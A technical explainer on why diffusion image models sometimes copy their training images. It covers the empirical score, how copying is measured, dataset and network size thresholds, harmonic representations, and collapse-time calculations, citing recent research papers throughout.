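# When diffusion models memorize and when they generalize: the transition and the random-features models that reproduce it

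## Why would a diffusion model copy its training data?

A diffusion model is a generative model, meaning that it learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, and produces new examples of the same kind. Engineers add random noise to the training examples and train a neural network to estimate that noise. To make a picture, they start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, removing a little of the noise each time. The image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E work this way, and related models produce video, audio and protein structures.

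Most of what diffusion models produce is new, but they sometimes copy their training data. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which leading image models, including Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, reproduced a non-negligible portion of their training images. This matters for privacy and copyright. Researchers call this copying memorization, and they call producing good new samples generalization. Whether a network memorizes or generalizes depends largely on how many examples it trained on and for how long. A network trained for a long time on a few hundred faces reproduces those faces, but it generates new ones if it trains on tens of thousands or for less time.

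Diffusion models can copy their training data because copying is the exact optimum of the standard training objective. Theorists have found a model that shows the same switch between memorizing and generalizing as diffusion models and is simple enough to solve exactly. It is a two-layer network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes.

### Adding noise and removing it

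Write x_0 for a clean example, a list of d numbers. A grayscale image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 1,024. The forward process shrinks the example and adds Gaussian noise:

x_t = e^(−t) x_0 + √Δ_t ξ, with Δ_t = 1 − e^(−2t).

Here ξ is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and t is the diffusion time, which measures how much noise the example carries. Training time, the number of steps for which the network has learned, is written τ. At t = 0.01 the image keeps 99% of its amplitude and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14. At t = 1 the image keeps 37% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.93, and by t = 3 the image keeps only 5%. The squares of the two coefficients add up to one, so data with unit variance keep unit variance at every noise level. The formula solves the stochastic differential equation dx = −x dt + √2 dB, where B is Brownian motion,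 the continuous version of a random walk.

Generation runs this equation backwards. Let P_t be the probability density of the noised data at time t. A theorem that Anderson proved in 1982 gives the reverse equation,

−dx = [x + 2 ∇log P_t(x)] dt + √2 dB,

with t falling from a large value to zero. Start it from Gaussian noise, and at every t the points it produces have almost the same distribution as the noised data, so that at t = 0 they have the distribution of the clean data. The one unknown in the equation is ∇log P_t, the score. It attaches to each point an arrow in the direction in which the noised data become denser most quickly.

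Nobody can compute the score directly, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs. Denoising score matching, the usual training method, gets round this. For one known clean example x_0, the noised point is Gaussian around e^(−t) x_0, and the gradient of its log-density is −(x_t − e^(−t) x_0)/Δ_t, which equals −ξ/√Δ_t. Averaging this over all the clean examples that could have led to the same noised point x gives the score exactly:

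∇log P_t(x) = −E[ξ | x_t = x] / √Δ_t.

So the best guess of the noise, given the noisy point, is the score up to a known factor. Squared error has the convenient property that the conditional average minimizes it, and the training loss is therefore

average of ‖√Δ_t s(x_t, t) + ξ‖²,

where s is the network's estimate of the score. George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, show that this loss equals the squared distance from the true score up to a scale factor and an offset that do not depend on s. Minimizing one minimizes the other. The same information also yields a best guess of the clean example, [x + Δ_t s(x, t)] / e^(−t), and this form makes the copying easiest to see.

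### The optimum on a finite training set

All of this assumes an average over the true data distribution. A real project has n training examples x_1, …, x_n and averages over those. The algebra goes through unchanged, except that the "true distribution" is now a list of n points, each with probability 1/n. Adding noise to the list turns it into a mixture of n Gaussian bumps of variance Δ_t, one on each training example after the shrinkage by e^(−t):

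P_t^emp(x) = (1/n) Σ_i N(x; e^(−t) x_i, Δ_t I).

Take the logarithm, differentiate, and the result is the empirical score,

s_emp(x, t) = [e^(−t) Σ_i w_i(x) x_i − x] / Δ_t,

with weights

w_i(x) = exp(−‖x − e^(−t) x_i‖² / 2Δ_t) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − e^(−t) x_j‖² / 2Δ_t).

In machine learning, exponentials divided by their sum are called a softmax. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) derives this closed form directly from the training loss, and George and colleagues note that it is the only minimizer when the loss is averaged over all possible noise.

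Each weight w_i(x) is the probability that the noisy point x came from training example i, and the weighted sum Σ w_i x_i is the best guess of the clean example. How the guess behaves depends on the noise level. When the noise is heavy, the weights are all nearly equal, and the guess is the average of the whole training set. When the noise is light, one weight takes everything, as Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, show by taking the two limits. The ratio of two weights makes the second case plain:

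w_i / w_j = exp[(D_j² − D_i²) / 2Δ_t],

where D_i is the distance from x to the shrunken example i. If example i is nearer than example j by any margin at all, the ratio goes to infinity as Δ_t goes to zero. The guess becomes the nearest training example, and the score becomes an arrow towards it whose length grows like 1/Δ_t. The backward trajectory has nowhere else to go.

Anderson's theorem gives the same conclusion without taking a limit. The reverse equation passes through the same distributions as the forward process, in reverse order. If it uses the score of the noised training set, it ends at t = 0 with each training example having probability 1/n and every other image having probability zero. In practice, samplers take finitely many steps and stop at a small positive t, so they return training examples with a trace of noise.

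In high dimension the training points lie far apart, so one weight dominates while the sample is still very noisy. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) points out that the exact empirical score therefore selects a training example very early in the reverse process, and that only a training set exponentially large in the dimension would prevent this.

In supervised learning, a large network can fit its training labels perfectly and still predict well on new inputs, which is called benign overfitting. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, stress that this cannot happen in diffusion models, because a model that reaches the global minimum of its training objective copies its training data. Baptista and Dasgupta (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, conclude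 that something must keep the network from reaching that minimum. This could be a penalty in the loss, a network too small to represent the empirical score, or stopping training early.

### Two training points

The smallest interesting case fits on one line. Let the training set be the two numbers −1 and +1. The weights on them are proportional to exp(−(x ± e^(−t))²/2Δ_t), the squares of x cancel, and the best guess of the clean point is

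tanh(e^(−t) x / Δ_t).

The hyperbolic tangent rises from −1 to +1, and the rise is steep when the factor multiplying x is large. For comparison, suppose the true distribution is the standard normal and the two training examples happened to land on −1 and +1. The comparison is fair because the two-point distribution and the standard normal both have mean 0 and variance 1. Standard normal data remain standard normal at every t as noise is added, so the population score (the score of the true distribution) is −x, and the best guess of the clean point is e^(−t) x. The table gives values at x = 0.3 as the noise falls.

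| Diffusion time t | Weight on +1 | Best guess, two training points | Best guess, standard normal | Empirical score | Population score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.11 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.66 | −0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.29 | 6.8 | −0.30 |

At t = 1 the empirical and population scores are almost the same, because the noise has blurred the two training points into nearly a bell curve. A model that fitted the empirical score perfectly at this noise level would do no harm. At t = 0.05 the empirical score has the opposite sign from the population score and is more than twenty times as large. It pulls a point at 0.3 toward the training example at +1, although nothing is special about +1 under the true distribution. Memorization therefore comes from low noise levels, where the empirical score is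 steep and jagged and the population score is smooth. A network that learns smooth functions more easily than jagged ones could train for a long time and stay close to the population score.

### Overfitting, copying and missing the distribution

People use "memorization" for at least three failures, which Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) separate in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*. A model overfits when its loss on the training examples approaches the minimum and is well below its loss on fresh ones. It memorizes when the samples it generates collapse onto training examples. It fails to generalize when it does not match the true distribution. One failure does not imply another. For example, a model that generates only noise copies nothing but still misses the distribution completely. The paper also proves that very wide networks in a special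 training regime can overfit without copying.

**Overfitting** shows in the gap between training and test loss. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on small grayscale faces from the CelebA collection and computed the loss on all n training images and on 2,048 held-out ones, always at the low noise level t = 0.01. The held-out images are needed because even the true score leaves some error, and nobody knows how much it leaves for photographs. For standard normal data the error is e^(−2t) per coordinate, which is 0.98 at t = 0.01, barely below the 1.0 that a model gets by predicting zero noise. Photographs have much more structure, so their error is lower. On a training image in high dimension, the empirical score has a far smaller error than the true score, because its weights concentrate on that image and subtracting the image from x_t gives the noise almost exactly. A training loss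 far below the true score's error is therefore a sign that the network recognizes its training examples.

The loss gap does not reliably show whether the sampler produces copies. Kaiser and Kollmann found substantial gaps in EDM and EDM2, two families of high-quality image generators, but such gaps do not require exact copies in the output. The gap was largest at intermediate noise levels, so measuring it at a single t may miss most of it. The held-out loss alone is even less reliable. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained six models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet images. The share of copied samples rose to 100% in all but the model with the most data, and the validation loss kept falling throughout. Bonnaire and colleagues did see the test loss start to rise, possibly because they measured it at one low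 noise level, whereas Sule and colleagues define a loss that averages over all noise levels.

Detecting copying requires examining the generated samples. The common test finds a generated image's nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the training set by pixel distance, then divides the first distance by the second. The ratio is close to 1 for an original image, which is about equally far from both neighbours, and close to 0 for a copy, which is much closer to one training image than to the next. Bonnaire and colleagues count a sample as memorized when the ratio is below 1/3, and they report the memorized fraction of 10,000 samples. Sule and colleagues object that generating that many samples at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. A worse flaw is that if the training set contains the same photograph twice, a perfect copy of it is almost no distance from both, so the ratio no longer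 flags it. Earlier work blames duplicates for much of the copying in real systems, so the test fails where copying is most likely. Pixel distance can also miss a copy that the model has shifted or recoloured.

Marion and Wu instead pass the images through SSCD, a network built for finding copies, and count a sample as memorized if its features have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of some training image. This handles altered copies better, but the results depend on which similarities SSCD can detect. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes most definitions of this kind as ad hoc, and the cut-offs of 1/3 and 0.6 are conventions.

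Researchers usually measure a model's distance from the true distribution with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They feed generated and real images through Inception, an image classifier, and record its internal features. They then summarize each set of features by its mean and covariance matrix and compute a distance between the two summaries. A lower FID is better. Bonnaire and colleagues compare 10,000 generated images with 10,000 test images.

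FID does not detect copying. Training and test images come from the same distribution, so a set of faithful copies of many training images resembles the test images about as closely as new pictures would. In models they trained on 2,048 or more images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, Marion and Wu found that FID to the training images and FID to the test images stayed nearly identical even as the models went from producing novel images to producing copies. They conclude that none of the standard metrics separates novelty, the absence of copies, from fidelity, the closeness of the samples to real data. Experimenters therefore need to report both FID and a copy count, since a good value of either alone proves little.

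Theoretical papers often generate no samples, so they define memorization in other ways. George and colleagues say that a model memorizes when its learned score is close to the empirical score and far from the true one. Marion and Wu date the onset of memorization in their experiments to when test loss and training loss separate. Both choices are reasonable, but they measure overfitting. Bonnaire and colleagues found that copies appear only some time after the losses separate, so "memorization time" may not refer to the same event in different papers.

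### Phase transition or crossover

Much of this theory comes from statistical physicists, who call the switch between generalizing and copying a transition. A phase transition is an abrupt change in the collective behaviour of a system with very many parts, at a definite value of some control parameter. For example, water freezes at 0 °C, and iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C. The change is truly abrupt only in the limit of infinitely many parts. In a finite system every measurable quantity changes smoothly, so physicists identify a transition by studying larger and larger systems and checking that the change grows steeper around a fixed point. In a crossover, the change between two kinds of behaviour stays gradual however large the system becomes.

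The softmax weights in the empirical score have the form of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system at a given temperature. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the noise variance acts as the temperature, and *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) works out the rest of the comparison. The training examples are the states, and the energy of each is half its squared distance from the noisy sample. The system cools as the reverse process removes noise, and copying corresponds to condensation, when all the probability gathers on a single state.

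The two-point example shows why dimension matters, because with a single coordinate the best guess changes gradually. Mirafzali and Marinescu show that the density of the noised points has one peak for t above ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 and two peaks below it, and that the equation for the peaks is the one that describes a simple magnet. But the best guess at x = 0.3 rises smoothly as t falls past this threshold, from 0.13 to 0.40 to 0.63.

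In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) took data in two equal Gaussian clusters in d dimensions and ran the reverse process down to time t. They then split the trajectory into two clones with independent noise and measured how often both ended in the same cluster. This probability rises from one half early in the reverse process, when the trajectory has not yet committed to a cluster, to one near the end. Plotted against t divided by ½ log d, the curves become steeper as d grows, all crossing at a probability of about 0.775, and the curve becomes a jump for infinite d. This is a true phase transition in the choice of cluster, and it happens before any copying.

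The later step, in which the trajectory falls towards one training example, also becomes a sharp threshold when the dimension and the number of examples grow together. Biroli and colleagues compare it to the formation of a glass. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds both steps in models of binary rather than continuous data. It identifies the choice of a class as a second-order transition, where the state changes continuously but its rate of change does not. It identifies the fall towards a single example as a condensation.

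These sharp thresholds are in diffusion time, and they assume a network that has learned the empirical score perfectly. Whether a real network copies its training data depends on the number of examples, the size of the network and the length of training. A curve of copied samples that bends upwards as one of these changes is not enough to show a phase transition, because a crossover produces the same curve at any single size. George and colleagues describe a crossover, rather than a phase transition, in their random-features model. It occurs where the number of features, the units in the frozen first layer, equals the number of training examples.

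## How do dataset size and network size decide whether a model copies?

In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues found copies of training images in the output of released image generators. Carlini and colleagues also found copies in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), but such copies are rare. Carlini's team identified 50 training images among 175 million pictures from Stable Diffusion, and 200 to 300 among about a million pictures from small models trained on CIFAR-10.

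A network that reached the exact optimum of the training objective would produce copies every time, so these networks stop well short of it. In 2023 several groups tried to find out where they stop, mostly by training one kind of network on smaller and smaller sets of images. *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, a 2023 workshop paper by Yoon, Choi and colleagues, proposed that generalization and memorization exclude each other, and that a diffusion model generalizes when it lacks the capacity to memorize. The paper also introduced the cut-off of 1/3 in the distance-ratio test for copies.

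### The largest training set that a network copies

Gu, Du and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They trained an EDM network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and found no copies among 10,000 generated images at any point in training. The share of copies stayed close to zero with 20,000 or 10,000 training images and became noticeable with 5,000 or 2,000. They then trained ten times longer, for 40,000 passes through the data. With 1,000 images, more than 90% of the samples were copies, but with 5,000 the network still failed to reproduce a large part of its training set. In each comparison, every run made the same number of passes, so the network saw each image equally often whatever the size of the set.

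"On Memorization in Diffusion Models" defines effective model memorization as the largest training set at which at least 90% of the generated samples are copies. For the paper's standard network, it is about 1,000 images at 32 × 32 pixels. With the same network, it rises to slightly above 4,000 at 16 × 16 and about 8,000 at 8 × 8.

The network's shape matters as well as its size. These models are U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink the image in stages and enlarge it again, with shortcuts (skip connections) between stages of equal resolution. Gu and colleagues widened theirs from 128 to 320 channels, which brought it to 219 million parameters, and the largest copied set grew about fourfold, to 5,000 images. Adding layers worked only up to a point. The copied set grew as they went from 2 to 6 blocks per resolution and then shrank, and a network with 12 blocks and 138 million parameters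 copied only between 1,000 and 2,000 images. The parameter count alone therefore does not predict the threshold. Other choices moved it too, some of them a great deal:

| What changed | Training images | Copies before | Copies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from 0 to 0.05 | 2,000 | 61% | 0.03% |
| Batch size from 128 to 768, learning rate in proportion | 2,000 | 57% | 63% |
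| U-Net design from DDPM++ to NCSN++ | 1,000 | over 90% | about 45% |
| Random labels, from 1 possible label to 1,000 | 5,000 | about 10% | over 90% |
| From no labels to a unique label for each image | 50,000 | 0% | over 65% |

The last two rows are surprising because random labels carry no information about the pictures. The formula for the empirical score suggests why they have such an effect. When the network receives a label along with the noisy image, the softmax runs only over the training images with that label. If every image has its own label, the sum has a single term, so the best guess of the clean image is that training image at every noise level. The network no longer has to work out which of 50,000 images a noisy point came from, because the label identifies it. An EDM network has about 56 million parameters, and even allowing for the extra ones that store the labels, a network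 of this kind evidently has room to reproduce a large share of CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with a reading of the dichotomy in which storage is the only limit.

The same team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small subsets of Imagenette, a ten-class selection from the photograph collection ImageNet. After full fine-tuning on 400 images, 47% of the samples were copies if the prompts named the class and 22% if every prompt read "a picture". With 2,000 images, both figures fell to 0.2% or less. Pretraining on billions of images did not prevent the copying at 400 images. Low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts the update of each weight matrix to a few directions, produced no copies at rank 16 even with 400 images.

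### Two networks, separate training sets, the same face

A low copy count shows only that a model makes new images. A more demanding test is whether what the model learned depends on which images it was trained on. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) came close to this test in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*. They gave two different models the same starting noise and used samplers that add no further noise, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image for each model. Their reproducibility score is the share of 10,000 starting noises for which the two images have an SSCD similarity above 0.6. A second score is the share of generated images that are not this similar to any training image.

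When trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, different models produced the same images from the same starting noise because they all returned the same training images, and their output matched what the exact empirical score would generate. This agreement broke down with more data and returned with still more, now on images that were not in the training set. Among seven models trained on the full dataset with different architectures, training methods and samplers, even the least similar pair agreed on 70% of the starting noises. In another experiment, one trained model served as the data source, so that the true distribution was known, and a second model trained on its samples agreed with it on 80%.

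However, all these models had learned from the same or overlapping sets of pictures. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) removed that overlap in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They took the CelebA faces at 80 × 80 pixels, discarded near-duplicates, and drew two sets with no image in common. They trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each set, then generated images with both networks from the same starting noise. They repeated this with set sizes from 1 to 100,000 faces.

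With up to 100 faces, each network returned a face from its own training set, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled anything in either set. The errors on training and test images were far apart for the small sets and equal at every noise level for 100,000 faces. From some starting noises, the two networks still reached different faces. Their trajectories split around the middle of the process, which the team links to the instabilities that Biroli and colleagues predicted.

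The result does not depend on faces or on this one network. Photographs of bedrooms gave the same convergence at 100,000 images, and a plain convolutional network with only 700,000 parameters converged with 20,000 bedroom images per set at 32 × 32 pixels. A U-Net trained on 100 bedroom images showed an intermediate form of copying. It assembled its samples from patches of different training images, which a test for whole copies could miss.

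Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalization as near-zero model variance, meaning that the learned function barely changes when the network is trained on a different sample from the same distribution. This does not measure bias, the distance between the learned function and the true score, because two networks can agree and both be wrong. The good quality of the generated faces suggests that the bias is small, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not guarantee this.

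Kadkhodaie's team also varied the image size from 20 × 20 to 160 × 160 pixels. Larger images needed more training data to close the gap between training and test error, though going from 80 to 160 pixels added much less to the amount needed than going from 40 to 80. This seems at odds with the CIFAR-10 results from Gu's team, where larger images were harder to copy. The difference is probably due to the networks. Kadkhodaie's team used about four times as many parameters for each fourfold increase in pixels, from 360,000 to 31 million, while Gu's team kept the network fixed. The teams also used different measures, since Kadkhodaie's measured a loss gap and Gu's counted copies.

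### Harmonic bases

One hundred thousand images is a tiny sample of the possible distributions over 6,400 pixels. For two networks to settle on the same function, something other than the data must be narrowing the choice. The team looked for it in the local behaviour of the trained denoiser f, which takes a noisy image y (here the clean image x plus noise of variance σ², without shrinkage) and returns a guess of x. They had removed all additive constants from the network, and for such a network the output equals its Jacobian, the matrix of responses of each output pixel to each input pixel, multiplied by the input. Treating that matrix as symmetric, which it nearly is, gives

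f(y) = Σ_k λ_k(y) ⟨y, e_k(y)⟩ e_k(y).

The denoiser breaks the noisy image into patterns e_k and multiplies each by a factor λ_k. It keeps a pattern if the factor is near 1 and removes it if the factor is near 0. Both the patterns and the factors depend on the image.

How well this works depends on the patterns e_k. Keeping a pattern adds its noise, σ², to the error, and dropping it adds ⟨x, e_k⟩², the squared component of the image along it. The error is smallest when the denoiser keeps only the patterns for which ⟨x, e_k⟩² exceeds σ², which gives a total of about Σ_k min(⟨x, e_k⟩², σ²). This total is small when a few patterns hold most of the image. If the squared coefficients, in decreasing order, fall like k^(−(α+1)), then about σ^(−2/(α+1)) of them exceed σ². Each of these adds σ² to the error, so the total scales as σ^(2α/(α+1)), which is smaller when the coefficients decay faster.

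The network trained on 100,000 faces kept wave patterns that oscillate along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas, and become finer as λ_k falls. The team calls these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases, and conjectures that the architecture and the training favour them whatever the data. Because the best patterns for faces are unknown, the team built image classes with known best patterns to test the conjecture.

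One class consists of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, and the experimenter sets the degree of smoothness α. Earlier mathematical work showed that wave patterns adapted to the contours are near-optimal for this class and derived the best possible rate at which the error falls. The trained networks matched that rate for the values of α tested.

Images of disks that vary in position, size and two brightness levels were harder for the networks. These images have five degrees of freedom, so at low noise an ideal denoiser keeps five patterns and its error is 5σ². The network kept those five patterns, but it also kept extra waves along the disk's edge and in the background. These waves let noise through, and the network fell further behind the ideal denoiser as the noise level decreased.

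The team also shuffled the pixels of every face with one fixed permutation. An ideal denoiser would do equally well on the shuffled faces, since it could undo the shuffle, denoise and shuffle again. The network did much worse on them than on ordinary faces. The failures are better evidence for the conjecture than the successes, because a network that learned whatever its data required would not have kept useless waves on the disks.

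Harmonic bases may explain why U-Nets generalize so early, but they are unlikely to be the general reason different networks produce the same images. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports harmonic patterns in convolutional U-Nets, but reports that a diffusion transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, does not appear to favour them. Yet one of the seven models that Zhang's team compared was built on transformers, and it produced largely the same images as the U-Nets from the same noise. Convolutions are also local, meaning that each output pixel depends on nearby input pixels, and this offers a separate explanation.

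### What copying costs in parameters

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that a network's size must grow with the number of training examples for it to implement the empirical score, whereas the true score has a more compact representation. This growth is plausible because the formula for the empirical score contains every training example. The CIFAR-10 training set contains about 154 million numbers (50,000 × 3,072), nearly three times the parameter count of EDM. The theory also led to a pruning method that reduced copying in diffusion transformers while maintaining image quality.

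With the training that people use, though, a network stops copying long before its storage is full, so comparing its parameter count with the size of the dataset does not give the threshold. The widest network that Gu's team trained had 219 million parameters but copied reliably only up to 5,000 images, or 15 million pixel values. That is 14 parameters per value, and photographs can be compressed to take up even less space.

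*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* compares the weighted training losses of two models, using synthetic data and data with an image-like structure. One model generalizes fully, and the other has too few parameters to fit the whole training set. Past a crossover point, the generalizing model has the higher loss, so lowering the loss leads away from the generalizing solution even though the network is too small to reach the exact optimum. This corrects the 2023 dichotomy in one respect, because a network that cannot memorize the whole training set can still reach a lower training loss by not generalizing.

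The dichotomy also fails in the opposite direction, since *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) shows that networks with far more parameters than copying requires still generalize for a while before they start to copy. So a network needs enough capacity to copy, but whether it does also depends on its training. Marion and Wu observe that researchers have attributed generalization to capacity limits, implicit effects of optimization and architectural preferences, and that how the three interact remains unclear. Kaiser and Kollmann found that even before any copies appear, larger and longer-trained models develop a greater relative affinity to their training images, while their similarity to held-out images does not fall.

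### Which images a model copies

A model in the middle of the transition produces both copies and new images, and some training images are more likely to be copied than others. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained U-Nets on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CelebA and measured each training image's isolation as its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. They generated 4,000 images from each model, assigned each to its nearest training image, and computed the share of copies. This share was higher for more isolated training images. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first where the images lie close together and last where they are sparse.

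Merger and Goldt explain the pattern by counting neighbours. Let p(x) be the probability that a random image from the true distribution falls within a fixed distance of the point x. On average, n·p(x) images in a training set of size n then fall within that distance. They let the dimension grow and n grow exponentially with it, so that this number goes either to infinity or to zero. Where it goes to infinity, many training images overlap and the model interpolates among them. Where it goes to zero, single examples dominate and the model copies. One model can therefore interpolate in some regions and copy in others.

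The same reasoning applies to classes of images. The models copied trucks and cars in CIFAR-10 more than aeroplanes and ships, which are less varied and often share a blue background. They also copied portraits with hats more than portraits without, and photographs more than handwritten digits when a dataset mixed the two.

Two features of the experiments weaken the result a little. The distance-ratio test is more likely to count a blurry copy as a copy when the original image is isolated, because the copy's second neighbour is far away. Merger and Goldt ran held-out images through the same procedure and got a nearly flat curve, so isolation alone does not make new images look like copies, but they did not test imperfect copies this way. They also trained every model for a million steps of 100 images, so each image was used 100,000 times when the training set had 1,000 images and 5,000 times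 when it had 20,000. Part of the fall in copying with dataset size may come from fewer repetitions.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained a diffusion model on 20,000 distinct strings from an artificial grammar that allows about 6 billion, in which some rules apply more often than others. For each training string, they recorded when in training it first appeared among 100,000 generated samples. Strings built from common parts appeared earlier than those built from rare ones. They found the same with 10,000 CelebA faces, estimating how common each face was from its 40 labelled attributes, such as hats, lipstick and baldness.

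They also found that the models copied fragments of training strings before they copied whole ones. The models produced these fragments more often than the grammar would by chance, starting with the most common ones, and used the rarer rules too little. The generated faces likewise drifted toward common attributes before copying became frequent, so a set of images can contain few copies and still have lost diversity. When the team made rare variants more frequent in the grammar, copying began later, especially when the variety was in the overall type of string rather than its details.

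The two results conflict less than their titles suggest because they measure different quantities. Aparicio Rodriguez's team measured when a training image first appears in the model's output. A face of a common type has more chances to appear because the model generates more faces of that type. Merger and Goldt measured how often a sample is a copy among the samples closest to a given training image. They note that only about 5% of CelebA portraits show a hat, so the model generates few copies of them overall, even though a sample near one is more likely to be a copy. The two studies also define rarity differently, one by distance between pixels and the other by frequency of attributes. Both results matter for privacy. A person's unusual picture is less likely to appear in a given batch, but a generated picture close to it is more likely to be a copy of it.

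### How sharp is the threshold?

The number of training images at which a network stops copying depends on the size and variety of the images, the width and design of the network, the labels or prompts, and the regularization, so a figure such as 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 applies only to one set-up. Copying declines gradually as the dataset grows. In the standard set-up of Gu's team, the share of copies was 92% with 1,000 images, 61% with 2,000 and about 10% with 5,000. At 8 × 8 pixels, it was 90% with about 8,000 images and above 60% with about 16,000.

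Zhang and colleagues describe a clear phase transition, and Kadkhodaie's team uses the same term. Their curves change quickly as the number of images increases by factors of ten or two, but a smooth crossover would look the same. Of these studies, only Merger and Goldt's compares a predicted sharp transition with data from trained networks, and the change in the data is gradual. They suspect that the finite dimension of real images blurs the jump, though their theorem also allows for fluctuations that would persist in infinite dimension. None of these experiments measured the share of generated images that are copies at several image sizes while scaling the network and the training set to match, which would be needed to settle the question.

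## How much data would be needed if training were perfect?

A network that learned the empirical score exactly would copy its training data, however large the training set. In practice, samplers stop at a small positive t, so they would avoid copying if the reverse process settled on a training example only at an even smaller t. More training data delays this settling, and Biroli and colleagues calculated by how much.

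This moment is called the collapse time, t_C. Earlier in the reverse process, at larger t, the noised training set is almost indistinguishable from the noised true distribution, so the empirical score steers the sample correctly. Below t_C, the noised training set consists of separate lumps, one around each example, and each trajectory falls into one of them.

### Comparing two volumes

When the dimension d is large, the squared length of the noise vector ξ is almost exactly d. The noised versions of each of the n training examples therefore lie close to the surface of a ball of radius √(dΔ_t), centred on the shrunken example. The true distribution, noised to the same level, fills a region that does not depend on the training set. At small t the n balls cover almost none of this region. They grow with t, and t_C is the time at which they fill the region.

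The calculation needs only one fact about high dimensions, which is that typical samples from a distribution fill a volume of about e^S, where S is the distribution's entropy. For a Gaussian with variance v in each of d coordinates, this volume is (2πe v)^(d/2). The n balls have v = Δ_t, and as long as they do not overlap their total volume is

n (2πe Δ_t)^(d/2).

If the clean data are Gaussian with variance σ², the noised data have variance σ²e^(−2t) + Δ_t, and they fill a volume of

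(2πe [σ²e^(−2t) + Δ_t])^(d/2).

Setting the two equal and using Δ_t = 1 − e^(−2t) gives

n = [1 + σ²/(e^(2t) − 1)]^(d/2),

and solving for t gives

t_C = ½ log(1 + σ²/(n^(2/d) − 1)).

Biroli and colleagues give the same formula for data in two Gaussian clusters of variance σ². The second cluster doubles the volume, which makes no difference to leading order when d is large.

They also derived t_C without the picture of balls. For a noisy point that came from example 1, they compared that example's term in the softmax with the sum of all the others. The other terms are exponentials of random numbers and vary so widely that a few can dominate the sum, so the central limit theorem does not apply. Physicists had already solved a sum of this kind in the random energy model, a simple model of a glass, and their methods lead to the same t_C. To find t_C for data that are not Gaussian, the team sets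 the entropy of the noised data equal to log n plus the entropy of one ball, and estimates these quantities from the training set. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* finds that the same criterion holds for binary data.

### Collapse in 32 × 32 images

For n = 32,768 grayscale images of 32 × 32 pixels (d = 1,024) with σ = 1, n^(2/d) is 1.0205 and t_C = ½ log(1 + 1/0.0205) ≈ 1.95. At that time the image keeps 14% of its amplitude and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.99. Although the sample looks like static, the training image that the reverse process will end at is already determined.

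Information theory explains how this can happen so early. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) shows that a model memorizes when the mutual information between its noisy observation and the clean data exceeds log n. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For Gaussian data and a model that observes the whole image, it is (d/2) log(1 + σ²e^(−2t)/Δ_t), which gives the same condition as the volume argument. Picking out one image among 32,768 = 2^15 takes 15 bits. At t = 1.95 a single pixel provides only about 0.015 bits, but 1,024 pixels together provide 15.

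The number of images enters the formula only through n^(2/d), so adding data barely delays the collapse:

| Training images (d = 1,024, σ = 1) | Collapse time t_C | Image amplitude left at t_C |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 12% |
| 32,768 | 1.95 | 14% |
| 10^9 | 1.61 | 20% |
| 10^32 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10^380 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10^872 | 0.01 | 99% |

With a realistic training set, stopping the sampler just before the collapse does not help, because the sample at t = 1.95 is still noise. Postponing the collapse to t = 0.01, where the picture is nearly clean, would take about 10^872 training images. This exponential growth with dimension is the curse of dimensionality.

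The collapse comes sooner when the model also receives a label, because the softmax then covers fewer images. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports this earlier collapse in experiments that sampled with exact empirical scores and counted the collapse from the first step where one weight exceeded 0.95. Raising the softmax temperature, which evens out the weights, delayed the collapse, and some trajectories then produced new images without ever collapsing.

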